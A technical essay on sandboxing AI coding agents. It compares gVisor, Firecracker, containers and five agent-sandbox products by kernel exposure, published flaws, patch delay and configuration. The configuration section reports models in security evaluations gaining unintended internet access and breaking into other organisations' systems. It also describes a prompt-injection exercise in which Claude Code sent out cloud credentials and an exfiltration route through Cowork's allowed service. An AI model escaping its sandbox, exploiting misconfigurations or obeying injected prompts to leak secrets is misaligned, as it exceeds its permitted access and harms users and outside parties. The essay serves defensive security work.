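The argument for gVisor and Firecracker is that a second kernel keeps hostile code away from the host kernel. Researchers have tested parts of this argument by measuring how much host-kernel code runs and by counting the kernel features a sandboxed program can reach, the flaws each project has published, and the data structures neighbouring sandboxes share. The platforms' ranking depends on the measure used.

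### How much of the host kernel runs

Anjali and colleagues ran the same programs directly on Linux, in an ordinary container, in gVisor and in Firecracker. Four small benchmarks stressed the processor, the network, memory allocation and file writing for ten minutes each, while a coverage tool recorded which lines of the host kernel's code ran. When they compared the platforms on each benchmark, they also recorded which lines ran on an idle machine, and counted a line only if it ran more often with the platform than without it.

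The kernel had 806,318 lines in total. The bottom row of the table counts every line that ran in at least one benchmark. The rows above it are sums of the overlaps that Anjali and colleagues published, rounded to the nearest hundred. The researchers gave no separate native figures for these rows.

| Benchmark | Native Linux | Firecracker | Container | gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | – | 50,000 | 72,200 | 78,000 |
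| Network | – | 56,600 | 76,200 | 80,600 |
| Memory | – | 53,100 | 72,000 | 76,800 |
| File writing | – | 63,100 | 71,800 | 79,400 |
| All four | 63,163 | 77,392 | 90,595 | 91,161 |

Firecracker ran 23% more host-kernel code than native Linux, containers 43% more and gVisor 44% more. gVisor ran 566 more lines of host-kernel code than containers did, even though it handles most system calls itself.

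### Why moving work out did not shrink the footprint

Part of the explanation is that the platforms use different parts of the kernel. On the processor benchmark, Firecracker used about 6,100 lines of KVM's code for x86 processors, gVisor about 3,500, and the container 16. Containers and gVisor each used about 1,700 lines of code from a file system that combines several folders into one view. Firecracker used none of that code because it reads and writes a single disk file.

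Much of the additional code was in functions that native Linux also runs. A kernel function may contain a branch that runs only if the process belongs to a control group or sends its data through a virtual network card. Isolation triggers these branches, so more lines of the same function run.

A line count also ignores how often each line runs, so a line that runs once counts as much as one that runs a million times. gVisor's Sentry requests memory from the host in 16 MB pieces, so a program that allocates a gigabyte in small amounts causes only 64 requests. During the memory benchmark, the container called the host kernel's main function for mapping memory more than a million times, gVisor 5,382 times and Firecracker 3,741 times. But even one call is enough for the function's lines to be counted. The second kernel had taken over most of the work but still needed the host's code.

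gVisor's networking shows the same pattern. The Sentry assembles packets and tracks connections itself, but the host still checks and forwards the packets. In the kernel's networking folder, gVisor ran about 19,000 lines, close to the container's 20,400. Firecracker ran about 12,400.

The extra layers' effect on speed depended on the workload. All four set-ups performed alike on the processor benchmark. A network round trip took 146 microseconds natively, 149 in a container, 319 in gVisor and 371 in Firecracker. On a 10-gigabit link, however, Firecracker matched native throughput, while gVisor reached only 0.8 gigabits a second with its own networking and 3 with the host's.

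### Code that runs and code an attacker can steer

If the Python snippet writes the monthly total to a file in a container, it chooses the path, the options and the system call, and the host kernel acts on all of them. In Firecracker, the host kernel also writes to a file, but Firecracker opened that file before the snippet started, so the snippet influences only the data and their position on the virtual disk. Both writes may run many of the same lines of host kernel code, but the snippet can reach a flaw in how the host kernel handles unusual paths only in the container.

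The count of 90,595 lines can also be too low, because benchmarks make ordinary requests rather than the rare ones an attacker looks for. Docker's default filter permits roughly 300 system calls, and four benchmarks exercise a small part of the code behind them. The count is therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of how much code a hostile program in a container could reach.

Robert O'Callahan raised this objection in a comment on Bottomley's *Measuring the Horizontal Attack Profile of Nabla Containers* (2018), a blog post that used a similar count. He argued that comparisons should measure the kernel code that a compromised container could exercise, weighted by how many bugs that code is likely to contain. Bottomley planned to use fuzzing for this, which feeds a program many random or altered inputs, but gVisor crashed under such tests at the time.

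*Unikernels as Processes* (2018) measures unikernels' access to host-kernel functions in ordinary use and under fuzzing. A unikernel is a program built together with only the operating-system code it needs. In ordinary use, unikernels that ran as restricted processes used 50% fewer host-kernel functions than the same unikernels in virtual machines. Under fuzzing, they could reach 98% fewer functions than normal processes could. The two percentages have different baselines, so they can't be compared directly, but the fuzzing result is more relevant to hostile code.

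Nabla Containers' *Refining the Isolation Metric* (2018) points out that counting kernel functions gives no credit for guards or namespaces, which add code to protect data. A container that runs an extra permission check therefore looks worse on this measure than a process that runs none.

Anjali and colleagues regard their coverage results as only a hint about security and call for richer workloads before anyone makes stronger claims. The results refute the simple claim that a second kernel reduces the amount of host-kernel code that runs, but they don't establish whether a second kernel reduces what an attacker can do with that code, which is the more important question.

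### Five products and six measures

A June 2026 study compared five sandbox products for AI agents on more than kernel code. Three use microVMs: e2b runs Firecracker, arrakis runs the Cloud Hypervisor monitor, and microsandbox uses the libkrun library. The fourth is gVisor, and the fifth, daytona, runs containers through Docker and its usual runtime, runc. The researchers distinguish each product from its engine, the underlying software that provides the isolation.

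They assume one operator who runs actively hostile code on their own machine, without outgoing network access. They exclude attacks between customers and leaks through shared hardware. This is similar to the situation of a developer who fears a hostile package, except that a coding agent usually needs some network access.

The study uses six measures:

1. how much of the kernel the sandbox exposes
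2. what hostile code can learn about the host by reading ordinary system files
3. which further Linux protections an operator can add
4. how many security flaws each engine has published
5. how quickly fixes reach the operator
6. how thoroughly each project tests its engine in public by fuzzing

The researchers ran all five products with default settings on one server for the first two measures. For the third, they observed which protections were active but mostly inferred from source code which ones an operator could add. The other three measures come from public records.

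### Exposure to the kernel

Under the heavy workload, the five products made 8, 13, 25, 41 and 62 distinct system calls to the host. These counts include only observed calls, so they have the same weakness as the 2020 line counts. The number of calls a sandbox's filter allows is a better guide to the worst case, because hostile code that took over the sandbox's own process could make any of them. Firecracker's filter allowed 55 calls and gVisor's allowed 84.

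The researchers also checked whether sandboxed code could reach 14 kernel features with a history of security flaws. It reached 5 in gVisor, 7 in e2b, 11 in both microsandbox and daytona, and 12 in arrakis. Arrakis, which uses microVMs, exposed more of these features than daytona, which uses ordinary containers. The counts are hard to compare, though, because code in a microVM makes its system calls to a guest kernel, while code in a container makes them to the host kernel. An attacker who reaches a feature in the guest kernel may still have to cross another boundary to reach the host.

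### What the sandbox reveals and what an operator can add

E2b and microsandbox revealed none of 28 possible facts about the host, while arrakis revealed one, gVisor two and daytona ten. The facts included the processor model, the amount of memory and the serial numbers of the disks. They can identify the machine, and the kernel and microcode versions can suggest which defences it lacks, but none of them would give the snippet the SSH key.

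The reasons for the leaks matter more than small differences in the count. An operator can stop arrakis's one leak by changing a setting. gVisor's two leaks come from system files that the Sentry does not yet imitate. Most of daytona's leaks result directly from sharing the host kernel, so only a different kind of sandbox would reliably remove them. The container's count can vary between runs because two of the checks depend on which disks the host has recently attached.

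The researchers also considered seven other Linux protections, including syscall filters, AppArmor, user namespaces and limits on the number of processes. By default, gVisor applied four, e2b two, arrakis and daytona one each, and microsandbox none. The researchers decline to rank the products by this count. gVisor's four protections are part of how it confines the Sentry, whereas a microVM uses them as a second barrier behind the virtual machine.

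They do compare how many protections an operator cannot add without changing the product's source code. The three microVM products had none, gVisor had one and daytona had five. Four of daytona's five arise because it starts containers in Docker's privileged mode, which among other things switches off the default syscall filter. Ordinary Docker containers do not have this problem, so daytona's result is poor evidence about containers in general.

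### Published flaws and fuzzing

In the two years to May 2026, runc had four published security flaws, gVisor had three, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor had two each, and libkrun had none. The researchers classified all four runc flaws, both Firecracker flaws and one Cloud Hypervisor flaw as at least potential escapes. None of the gVisor flaws allowed an escape to the host, though two could leak information about it.

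Firecracker shows the limits of a narrow interface. It had the lowest filter ceiling the researchers recorded, yet both of its flaws were potential escapes. The flaws were in Firecracker's own software, where a filter on host kernel calls does not correct mistakes. The study presents them as Firecracker's first potential escapes, although its own history lists one from before 2021.

The five engines had only 11 flaws between them, so a difference between two and three means little. Over the same period, the Linux kernel had about 3,500 flaws. That count includes flaws in drivers and features that many machines never use, and the researchers did not estimate how many sandboxed code could reach. They expect any flaw that an ordinary process can reach to affect containers directly. In a microVM, the same flaw would normally affect the guest kernel first.

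Fuzzing offers evidence about flaws that nobody has published yet. The gVisor project fuzzes its code continuously and publishes the results, as Linux does. runc has two fuzzing tests, which an outside service runs. Cloud Hypervisor has 18, but the project only checks that they compile. One of those tests covered a component in which an outside auditor found a serious flaw by hand in 2026. The researchers found no public fuzzing for Firecracker or libkrun, though AWS may well fuzz Firecracker privately.

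None of the five flaws whose origins could be traced, three in gVisor and two in Cloud Hypervisor, showed any sign of having been discovered by fuzzing. gVisor's fuzzing may still be effective, because its developers often fix a bug long before they publish it as a security flaw, and a bug that fuzzing catches early may never receive a public record.

### Why no published flaws does not mean no flaws

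libkrun's zero would put it first in a simple ranking by published flaws. The researchers leave it out of the ranking because the zero has three possible explanations: the code has no flaws, nobody has looked hard enough, or the developers fixed flaws without announcing them. They consider the second most likely, since they found neither public fuzzing nor an academic study of libkrun. This is Anderson's argument about attack teams in a weaker form. His teams at least tried to break in, whereas here there may have been no serious attempt.

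The number of advisories depends strongly on how people search for vulnerabilities. Wasmtime published 12 in April 2026, nearly all from a search with language models. That is one more than all five engines together published in two years. A similar search of libkrun could change its position in the comparison even if its code stayed the same.

### From 0 to more than 471 days

runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced the flaw. This shows good coordination, but not how long the developers had known about the flaw. gVisor released fixes for its four most recent flaws between 165 and 458 days before the public records appeared. This protected operators who always ran the latest version, but those on older versions had no public warning until the records appeared.

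The products differed far more than their engines did:

- gVisor's own releases had no delay, because the operator receives the engine directly.
- daytona was up to date when operators followed its instructions, which use the copy of runc that comes with Docker.
- microsandbox updated libkrun every one to three months.
- e2b's self-hosted version had kept the same Firecracker build for 399 days. It had lacked the fix for a serious published flaw for at least 44 days. The researchers could not see which version e2b's cloud service used.
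- arrakis had kept the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for more than 471 days, while that project made 12 releases. It had lacked one important fix for at least 90 days.

The 399 and 471 days are the ages of the chosen versions. The flaws became public later, so neither product was exposed to a known flaw for that whole time. Even so, 90 days with a published flaw is ample time for attackers to study the fix.

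How an operator installs a platform can matter as much as which platform they choose. An earlier version of the study assumed that daytona's users installed runc from Ubuntu's standard packages. Ubuntu had declined to add the fixes for three escape flaws to its runc package, so the researchers concluded that daytona's users would never get them. They later checked daytona's installation instructions and corrected the result from "never" to "current". An operator who ignores those instructions and uses Ubuntu's package still lacks the fixes.

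### The rankings side by side

| Measure | e2b | arrakis | microsandbox | gVisor | daytona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel features reached, of 14 | 7 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 11 |
| Host facts revealed, of 28 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Protections an operator cannot add, of 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Engine flaws published in two years | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Potential or actual escapes among them | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
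| Public fuzzing of the engine | None | Tests compiled, not run | None | Continuous | Limited |
| Age of engine version, or update pattern | 399 days (self-hosted) | Over 471 days | Updated every 1–3 months | Current | Current |

gVisor comes first for kernel exposure and fuzzing but fourth for revealed facts and for protections an operator cannot add. daytona is last or nearly last on most rows, yet it receives fixes far sooner than e2b or arrakis. An operator who chose by kind of sandbox alone would prefer arrakis to daytona and might then run an engine with a known escape flaw.

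The researchers do not combine the rows into an overall score, because the rows measure different problems with different remedies. An arrakis operator could remove most of the delay by installing a newer version of Cloud Hypervisor, but no update to daytona's containers would give them a separate kernel. An average would also need weights, which depend on the threat model. For example, someone who stores an SSH key on the host may care most about escapes and very little about whether the code can identify the processor's brand.

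The other reason is that the researchers have not yet audited how the products handle credentials, network access or software images, or tested whether each product still works with the added protections. They expect such results could overturn a ranking. Their figures also contradict their description of gVisor as the strongest product on five of the six measures. A more defensible reading is that gVisor has the best public evidence against escapes in this group, and that the evidence for microsandbox is too limited to rank it.

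### Locks as a measure of sharing

Sandboxes on the same machine can slow each other down. When Anjali and colleagues ran ten at once, each did 23% less work on the processor benchmark. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (Anjali and Swift, 2025) counts shared kernel locks to find out which kernel data structures neighbouring sandboxes share, which neither that study nor the five-product one traces. The kernel makes a process take a lock before changing a shared data structure, so that only one process changes it at a time. Two sandboxes that take the same lock therefore share kernel data.

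Anjali and Swift ran two copies of a program at once, recorded every lock each copy took in the host kernel, and matched the locks by memory address. The table gives the average number of shared locks for some of their workloads.

| Workload | Native Linux | Container | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image processing | 5.3 | 4.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Face detection | 6.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 0.3 |
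| Video conversion | – | 15 | 8 | 3.7 |
| Data caching | – | 2.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Memory allocation in 8 KB pieces | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 2.7 |

Firecracker usually shared the fewest locks. However, gVisor shared fewer for data caching, and the container shared fewer than either for small memory allocations. The most common shared structures were the lists of free memory pages and the file system's journal, a record of pending changes that protects the disk's contents in a crash. Two programs that write to different files still share the journal if the files are on the same disk volume.

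To test whether sharing a machine affected speed, Anjali and Swift ran one program and, every ten minutes, added another designed to strain the kernel with frequent system calls. File creation and deletion slowed markedly on native Linux and in containers but stayed fairly steady in Firecracker, though it was the slowest platform before the other programs were added. On the image, video and machine-learning tasks, no platform consistently isolated programs best.

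The number of shared locks is therefore only a rough predictor of interference, and a worse predictor of escapes, because a sandbox that shares few locks can still contain a fatal flaw. The measure also omits the network, the processor's caches and data that the kernel protects without locks. It is more relevant to denial of service, since a hostile program can slow its neighbours by using a shared structure heavily. Such delays might also carry one of Lampson's covert channels, though Anjali and Swift did not test this.

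### Versions, and what has changed since

| Study | Linux kernel | gVisor | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line counts, 2020 | 5.4 | January 2020 | 0.19.1 |
| Shared locks, 2025 | 6.1 | November 2023 | 1.10.1 |
| Five products, 2026 | 6.8 | Current release | 1.14.1, in e2b |

The filters permit more system calls than they did in 2020. Anjali and colleagues counted 36 permitted calls for Firecracker and 53 for gVisor, or 68 if gVisor used the host's networking. By 2026, the maximums were 55 for Firecracker and 84 for gVisor. Both remain far below the roughly 300 that Docker permits, but quoting the old figures understates how many system calls a compromised Firecracker or Sentry process can make.

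The 2020 results for gVisor also predate its changes to how it opens files and intercepts system calls. The explanation for the large footprint probably still holds, because gVisor and Firecracker still depend on the host for memory, storage and networking. But the exact line counts come from versions of the kernel, gVisor and Firecracker that few operators should still be running.

Newer designs try to narrow the interface again. *LITESHIELD* (Manakkal, Daughety and colleagues, 2025) divides the work of a guest kernel among several ordinary processes and needs 22 host system calls. That is fewer than either established engine needs, but LiteShield has no comparable record of public flaws and fixes.

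### The missing comparison with WebAssembly

None of these studies includes a WebAssembly runtime. An earlier comparison, *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (van Rijn and Rellermeyer, 2021), covers containers, secure containers, hypervisors and unikernels, but also omits WebAssembly runtimes. A developer choosing between Wasmtime and Firecracker to run the program that totals the customer records therefore has no shared set of measurements for comparing them.

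Part of the difficulty is finding a fair workload. The 2020 benchmarks are ordinary Linux programs, and a WebAssembly module cannot make the system calls they use. Researchers would have to compile each program to WebAssembly and choose which host functions to provide. Those functions would largely determine how much host-kernel code runs.

The line counts would also omit the compiler, which matters most. A compiler error can let a module read or write outside its own memory without any unusual system call, so a small kernel footprint would not show that the module is contained. A useful comparison would run one task, such as totalling the records, in a container, gVisor, Firecracker and Wasmtime. It would record the host calls that each permits, fuzz the compiler and the host functions as thoroughly as the virtual devices, and measure how long products that embed Wasmtime take to adopt its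 fixes.

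## Configuration: policies, defaults, credentials and patch delay

Arrakis ran an old version of Cloud Hypervisor because nobody had updated the one originally chosen. A sandbox's configuration is the set of choices, including which versions are installed, that determine what sandboxed code can do. Even a bug-free mechanism will enforce a harmful choice. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can access the files, credentials and network available to its environment.

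### What a configuration consists of

| Part | A sound choice for the monthly report | A choice that invites harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mounted folders | The project and the records | The whole home directory |
| Reachable addresses | The package registry, during installation only | Any web server |
| Credentials inside | None | The SSH key and cloud passwords |
| Defaults | Stop if the sandbox cannot start | Run the command without a sandbox |
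| Installed versions | Current kernel and sandbox | A version with a published escape flaw |
| State kept between runs | The finished report | Everything the last run left behind |

These choices affect one another. For example, a readable key or other secret in the sandbox and an open network each do less damage without the other. Defaults count as choices because an operator who changes nothing has accepted the maker's settings.

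Saved state in a sandbox is easy to overlook because it builds up without anyone deciding to keep it. NVIDIA warns that a long-running sandbox can collect passwords, source code and tools from earlier projects, which a later attacker may find. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a malicious instruction that gets into an agent's memory or instruction files takes effect in every later session, because the agent reloads those files each time it starts.

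The effect of a setting can also depend on which file it is in and on the software version. In Claude Code, a rule that hides the home directory but allows reading "." keeps the project readable if it is in the project's settings file, where the dot means the project folder. In the user's settings file, the dot means Claude Code's own settings folder, so the project stays hidden. According to Anthropic, before version 2.1.285 a project's settings could turn an exit from the sandbox back on after the user had switched it off.

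Sometimes the attacker writes the configuration. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let code run before the user agreed to trust a project. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during startup and ran a command they contained. It now waits for the user's consent before processing such settings, and ignores any project setting that would turn off file restrictions.

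### Is an outdated kernel a configuration fault?

Suppose a hostile package exploits a kernel flaw that was fixed two months ago, but the developer running it has not installed the update. The trusted computing base is faulty because the kernel's code is wrong, and the configuration is also faulty because a corrected version was available. It helps to ask separately whether correct code would have prevented the harm and whether a different setting would have.

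| Case | Would correct code have prevented it? | Would a different setting or version have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| A kernel flaw that nobody has reported | Yes | Not reliably, since nobody knows what to avoid |
| A published flaw whose fix the operator has not installed | Yes | Yes |
| A home directory mounted by mistake | No | Yes |

A flaw in an outdated kernel is therefore a fault in the trusted computing base from the start, and it is also a configuration fault once a fix is available. Anyone who sorts incidents by cause has to decide how to count those that fit both categories, because assigning them all to one makes the other look safer than it is. Someone other than the operator may also be at fault, as the makers of arrakis were.

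In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models undergoing security tests had gained unintended internet access and broken into other organisations' systems. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that all three companies pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving the same outside tester, Irregular. The companies' own statements support this only in part:

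- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms that a misconfiguration left internet access open in Irregular's test environment.
- Meta's disclosure also involved a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026).
- OpenAI (2026) describes a test that it ran itself, and gives the cause as a previously unknown flaw in software that the test environment relied on. No update would have helped, because no fix existed. By the test above, this was a faulty base.

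Anthropic's earliest incident was in April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until a review in July. A misconfiguration can last this long because no component fails and nothing reports an error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. When the company checked its internal tests, it found more misconfigurations that models had used, though none had led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

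### Three ways to do harm in a perfect sandbox

Even if the kernel, the sandbox and the processor work flawlessly, the developer can still lose the SSH key or the customer records through any of the following settings.

The developer mounts the home directory so that Git can find its settings, but the SSH key is in the same directory, so the snippet can read it without breaking a rule. Mounting the directory as read-only would stop the snippet from deleting the key but not from copying it. The model's judgement adds little protection here. In a February 2026 exercise, Anthropic's security testers persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have prevented the leak, because the request appeared to come from the user.

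**An allowed site that accepts uploads.** If a site the developer allows for downloads also lets account holders upload files, a hostile package can send the customer records to an attacker's account there. Anthropic had this problem with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. The sandbox worked as designed, but an outside researcher showed that a user's files could leave through Anthropic's own service, which the policy had to allow. Anthropic now regards each allowed site as a "capability grant" covering everything code can do at that address. Its proxy passes requests to the service only if they carry the session's own token, so files can no longer go to a stranger's account.

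A snippet that is allowed to write to the project folder can change files that a trusted program later runs outside the sandbox, such as Git's scripts, editor tasks and shell startup files. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to a long list of such files, and users can lift this protection only by switching off all file restrictions. But no list can cover every file that might later be run, because the agent's job is to change the project's code. If a hostile package alters a test file and the developer later runs the tests outside the sandbox, the altered code can open the developer's SSH key. The developer can avoid this by running the project's code only in a sandbox until somebody has reviewed the changes.

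Exceptions for particular tools create the same risk. A user can tell Claude Code to run a trusted tool, such as one that starts containers, outside the sandbox. If that tool takes its instructions from a file in the project, the agent can edit the file and then start the tool. Anthropic warns about this and recommends giving a tool access to the one extra folder or site it needs instead of exempting it.

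### How many developers use a sandbox

All of these settings apply only when a sandbox is running. Prasakis surveyed 80 people before building SideKernel, the microVM sandbox for macOS, and reported the results in October 2026. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38%) were running them in an isolated environment, 7 had stopped doing so, and 35 had never tried.

Prasakis recruited the 68 participants through professional contacts, a startup community in Zurich and university channels, and a third of them worked in cybersecurity. He calls the results anecdotal and expects real use to be considerably lower. Even if the participants had been a random sample, the true share of current users would probably lie between 28% and 50%.

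The survey may also have missed some sandbox use. Seven of the 35 who had never used an isolated environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough. Counting them as users would raise the share to 49%. But the survey did not check settings, and 59 of the 68 used Claude Code, whose sandbox is off by default, so some of the seven may have relied on a sandbox that was not running.

Of the 35 people without a sandbox, 21 had never considered using one, 11 did not know of a good option, and only 4 had looked into it and found it too difficult (respondents could give several reasons). Among the 33 current and former users, the most common complaints were about network connections and having to set up their tools again (8 each), followed by sharing files (7).

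SideKernel tries to remove these obstacles. It automatically mounts the folder in which the developer starts it, copies in Claude Code's extensions, and makes any network port that opens in the sandbox available on the Mac. But the agent can then delete anything in the mounted folder, and hostile code can use an open port to offer a malicious service to the host. If a developer starts SideKernel in the home directory, it also mounts their SSH key. Prasakis accepts the risks to the mounted folder and from the ports, arguing that people won't use a sandbox that gets in their way.

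SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each passed 19 of Prasakis's 23 tests of convenience features, and three other microVM sandboxes passed 12. Prasakis wrote both SideKernel and the tests. The tests only check whether a feature exists, so the scores don't show how well SideKernel contains hostile code, and nobody has formally reviewed its security.

### What the makers switch on

Because so many developers have never considered a sandbox, the maker's default often determines whether one runs. OpenAI enables Codex's sandbox by default. Claude Code users have to enable theirs, and on Windows it works only inside Windows Subsystem for Linux. Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox* describes a command and a setting that turn on the sandbox in the company's coding agent.

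Anthropic chose a permanent boundary for Cowork because its typical user cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. Claude Code originally left that judgement to developers, but Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. This is a good reason to give developers a default sandbox too. It would also save them time, since Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of requests by 84%.

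Even when a sandbox is enabled, other settings may let commands run outside it. Codex has a full-access mode that removes both the sandbox and the approval requests. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. It normally asks the user first, but if the user has already created a rule that allows the command, that rule also approves the unsandboxed retry. A strict mode disables these retries. An organisation that requires sandboxing therefore has to control these settings as well as enable the sandbox.

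### Default denial and policy tests

Configuration mistakes are easier to notice when a sandbox starts with no folders, network access or credentials and the operator adds only what the task needs. An operator who forgets to allow the package registry finds out at once, because the installation fails. But if the sandbox allows everything except listed items, forgetting to list the SSH key causes no visible problem. Saltzer and Schroeder gave this reason for default denial in 1975.

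NVIDIA recommends a tiered version for companies. Nobody can override the company's ban on access to the most sensitive files. The agent can freely change files in its project, except configuration files, and can take a few other actions that are specifically allowed. A person must approve anything else every time. NVIDIA opposes remembering approvals, since an attacker could reuse one given for a harmless purpose. Anthropic's 93% figure suggests that asking every time works only if requests are rare, so the permissions for routine work have to be right from the start.

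Policy tests check whether the sandbox enforces its rules. For the monthly report, the developer could run the following tests during the installation stage, using a dummy key and made-up records.

| Attempt from inside the sandbox | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Read the list of required packages | Succeeds |
| Download a package from the registry | Succeeds |
| Read the worthless key in the home directory | Fails |
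| Read the invented records | Fails |
| Connect to a test server that the policy does not allow | Fails |
| Upload a harmless file to the registry from another account | Fails |
| Change a script that Git runs | Fails |

The tests need to include attempts that should succeed, because otherwise a sandbox with a broken network connection would appear to have a perfect network policy. The tests also have to run in the same environment as the untrusted code. In Claude Code, a command that the user types at the agent's shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so Anthropic tells users to have the agent run the test commands instead.

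Fixed tests cover only the mistakes someone anticipated. For security evaluations, Anthropic also asks its partners to have the model look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to escape the sandbox. Anthropic specifies close human supervision and no internet access, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. A failed attempt is limited evidence that the sandbox is secure, as Anderson argued about human attackers, but a successful one reveals a fault before the real evaluation begins.

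### Credentials held outside

Code cannot steal a credential that never enters the sandbox. Suppose the company's package registry requires a token, a secret string that identifies the developer. Claude Code's masking feature swaps credentials much as Airlock's supervisor does, and the installation works like this:

1. The installer receives a placeholder in place of the token.
2. It sends the placeholder with its request, which goes through a proxy outside the sandbox.
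3. The proxy checks that the policy allows the destination and that the token may go there.
4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.

A hostile package can copy the placeholder, but the copy is useless outside the sandbox. While the sandbox runs, the package can still use the token through the proxy. If the token permits publishing, the package might publish malicious code under the developer's name. The token should therefore permit only downloads and expire soon. A stolen 15-minute token stops working within 15 minutes, whereas a stolen SSH key normally works until somebody revokes it.

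NVIDIA recommends a broker, a separate service that issues such tokens on request. Cowork gives each session its own limited token, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's main login.

Masking requires the proxy to decrypt the traffic so that it can make the replacement, so the proxy is part of the trusted computing base for any claim about the credential. For a credentials file, the user can configure masking with a pattern that identifies the secret part. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the real file readable. Anthropic advises users to block the file instead if the pattern might miss a secret in it.

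### Known images and actual settings

A sandbox usually starts from an image, a stored copy of its file system and installed programs. SideKernel identifies its Linux kernel and base file system by their hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one. A developer can compare hashes to confirm that two machines start from the same image.

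An image with a matching hash can still be unsafe. If the image contains an outdated program, pinning its hash preserves the flaw until somebody builds a new image. Reproducible builds provide stronger evidence of where an image came from, because other people can build it from the same source and check that the files are identical. Saving changes made inside a sandbox weakens both assurances. For example, SideKernel has a command that carries installed packages, including any hostile ones, into later sandboxes. NVIDIA suggests either creating a new sandbox for each task or command, or rebuilding a longer-lived one on a schedule, such as weekly.

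An operator can also write down the intended configuration and have a program compare it with the actual one before each run. The program would check the mounted folders, network rules, credentials and installed versions, and block the run if any differed. It should read the settings in effect, because a single settings file does not show how several files combine or how a new version changes the result. Claude Code can display most of its combined settings, which the program's author can use as a reference.

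Anthropic now asks for this kind of verification before every security evaluation. In the July incidents, it told the models that they had no internet access, but their machines did. Trying one connection from each machine before the tests began could have exposed the mismatch. This check would not have caught the problem in Cowork, where Anthropic had deliberately put its own service on the list of allowed sites.

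## Does a small trusted base matter more than configuration?

Some security engineers prioritize the code that enforces a sandbox's settings over the settings themselves, even though an operator can check the settings in seconds and replacing or verifying the code can take years. Hurst (2026), in *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, builds on an argument by the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi. Dai Zovi reasons that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit flaws, any unnecessary code they can reach becomes 10 to 100 times more of a liability. Defenders should therefore prioritize reducing the attack surface and the trusted computing base.

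Hurst traces this advice through fifty years of work, from Saltzer and Schroeder's "economy of mechanism" and the Orange Book to microkernels such as seL4. In Hurst's view, AI has not changed these principles but has shortened the time for applying them. An organisation that could once plan to remove surplus code within five years may now have six months.

### The argument and its scope

The reasoning has five premises:

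1. A claim that a sandbox confines code is no stronger than the trusted computing base it rests on.
2. The more code a hostile program can reach, the more exploitable flaws it can reach.
3. Configuration cannot repair flaws in the code that enforces it.
4. Only a small base can get a complete proof or an exhaustive review.
5. Capable models make the remaining flaws cheap to find.

Together they imply that careful settings cannot make up for a large trusted computing base, and that the problem gets worse as models improve. They don't imply that settings matter less. Older work mostly left that question aside. MITRE's 1979 specification of a trusted computing base, for example, covers hardware and software mechanisms and leaves administrative and personnel measures to other documents.

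### Settings on top of faulty code

AgentBound, a policy tool for agents, uses Docker, firewall rules and a list of permitted environment variables to limit what agents' tools can do. *AI Code Sandboxes* reports that AgentBound's developers acknowledge Docker and the Linux kernel as their trusted computing base. A serious flaw in either could let hostile code bypass the policy, however well the operator wrote it.

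Bernstein (2007), who wrote the widely used mail server qmail, goes further in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*. He calls the effort to minimize programs' privileges a distraction, because it may limit the damage from a security hole but almost never closes the hole. In his example, researchers had stopped the program that looked up internet addresses for the Netscape browser from reading the disk. A bug in that program could still give an attacker control of the user's web connections, so somebody had to fix it anyway.

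A 2018 review of Bernstein's paper accepts its overall argument but doubts its claim that minimizing privilege brings no progress at all. The monthly report supports that doubt, because leaving the home directory out of the sandbox removes the Python interpreter from the trusted computing base for the SSH-key claim.

Bernstein's best example also relies on settings. He describes using standard Unix limits to build an "extreme sandbox" in which an image converter can only read one image, write another and use a fixed amount of memory. An attacker who takes over the converter can choose the output image, but could have done that anyway with a malicious input file. The sandbox protects the user's other files from the converter's bugs without changing the converter's code. Settings can therefore remove code from the trusted base, but they cannot fix bugs in the code that remains, including the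 kernel that enforces the limits.

### Counting lines and counting flaws

*The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) cites an estimate that code has 6 bugs per thousand lines on average and 0.5 to 1 at best. At the lowest rate, the 26-million-line Linux kernel of the time would have had about 13,000 bugs, and a 9,000-line microkernel would have had four or five. Most bugs are not exploitable, but a single exploitable one may be enough for an attacker.

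Line counts don't measure code quality, which can vary more than size. In mid-1998, qmail had about 125,000 words of code and its main rival, Sendmail, had about 232,000. Bernstein knew of four bugs in the qmail 1.0 releases, while Sendmail's release notes reported hundreds in the versions he compared. He was judging his own software, but the $500 he offered in 1997 for the first demonstrated security hole in it was still unclaimed ten years later. He had isolated none of qmail's code, and he attributes its security record to having very few bugs.

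Language matters too, since Go and Rust prevent most of the memory errors that C allows. These differences weaken any comparison between projects by size alone. Less code is still an advantage within one project, because the same programmers working in the same language will usually make fewer mistakes in 10,000 lines than in 90,000.

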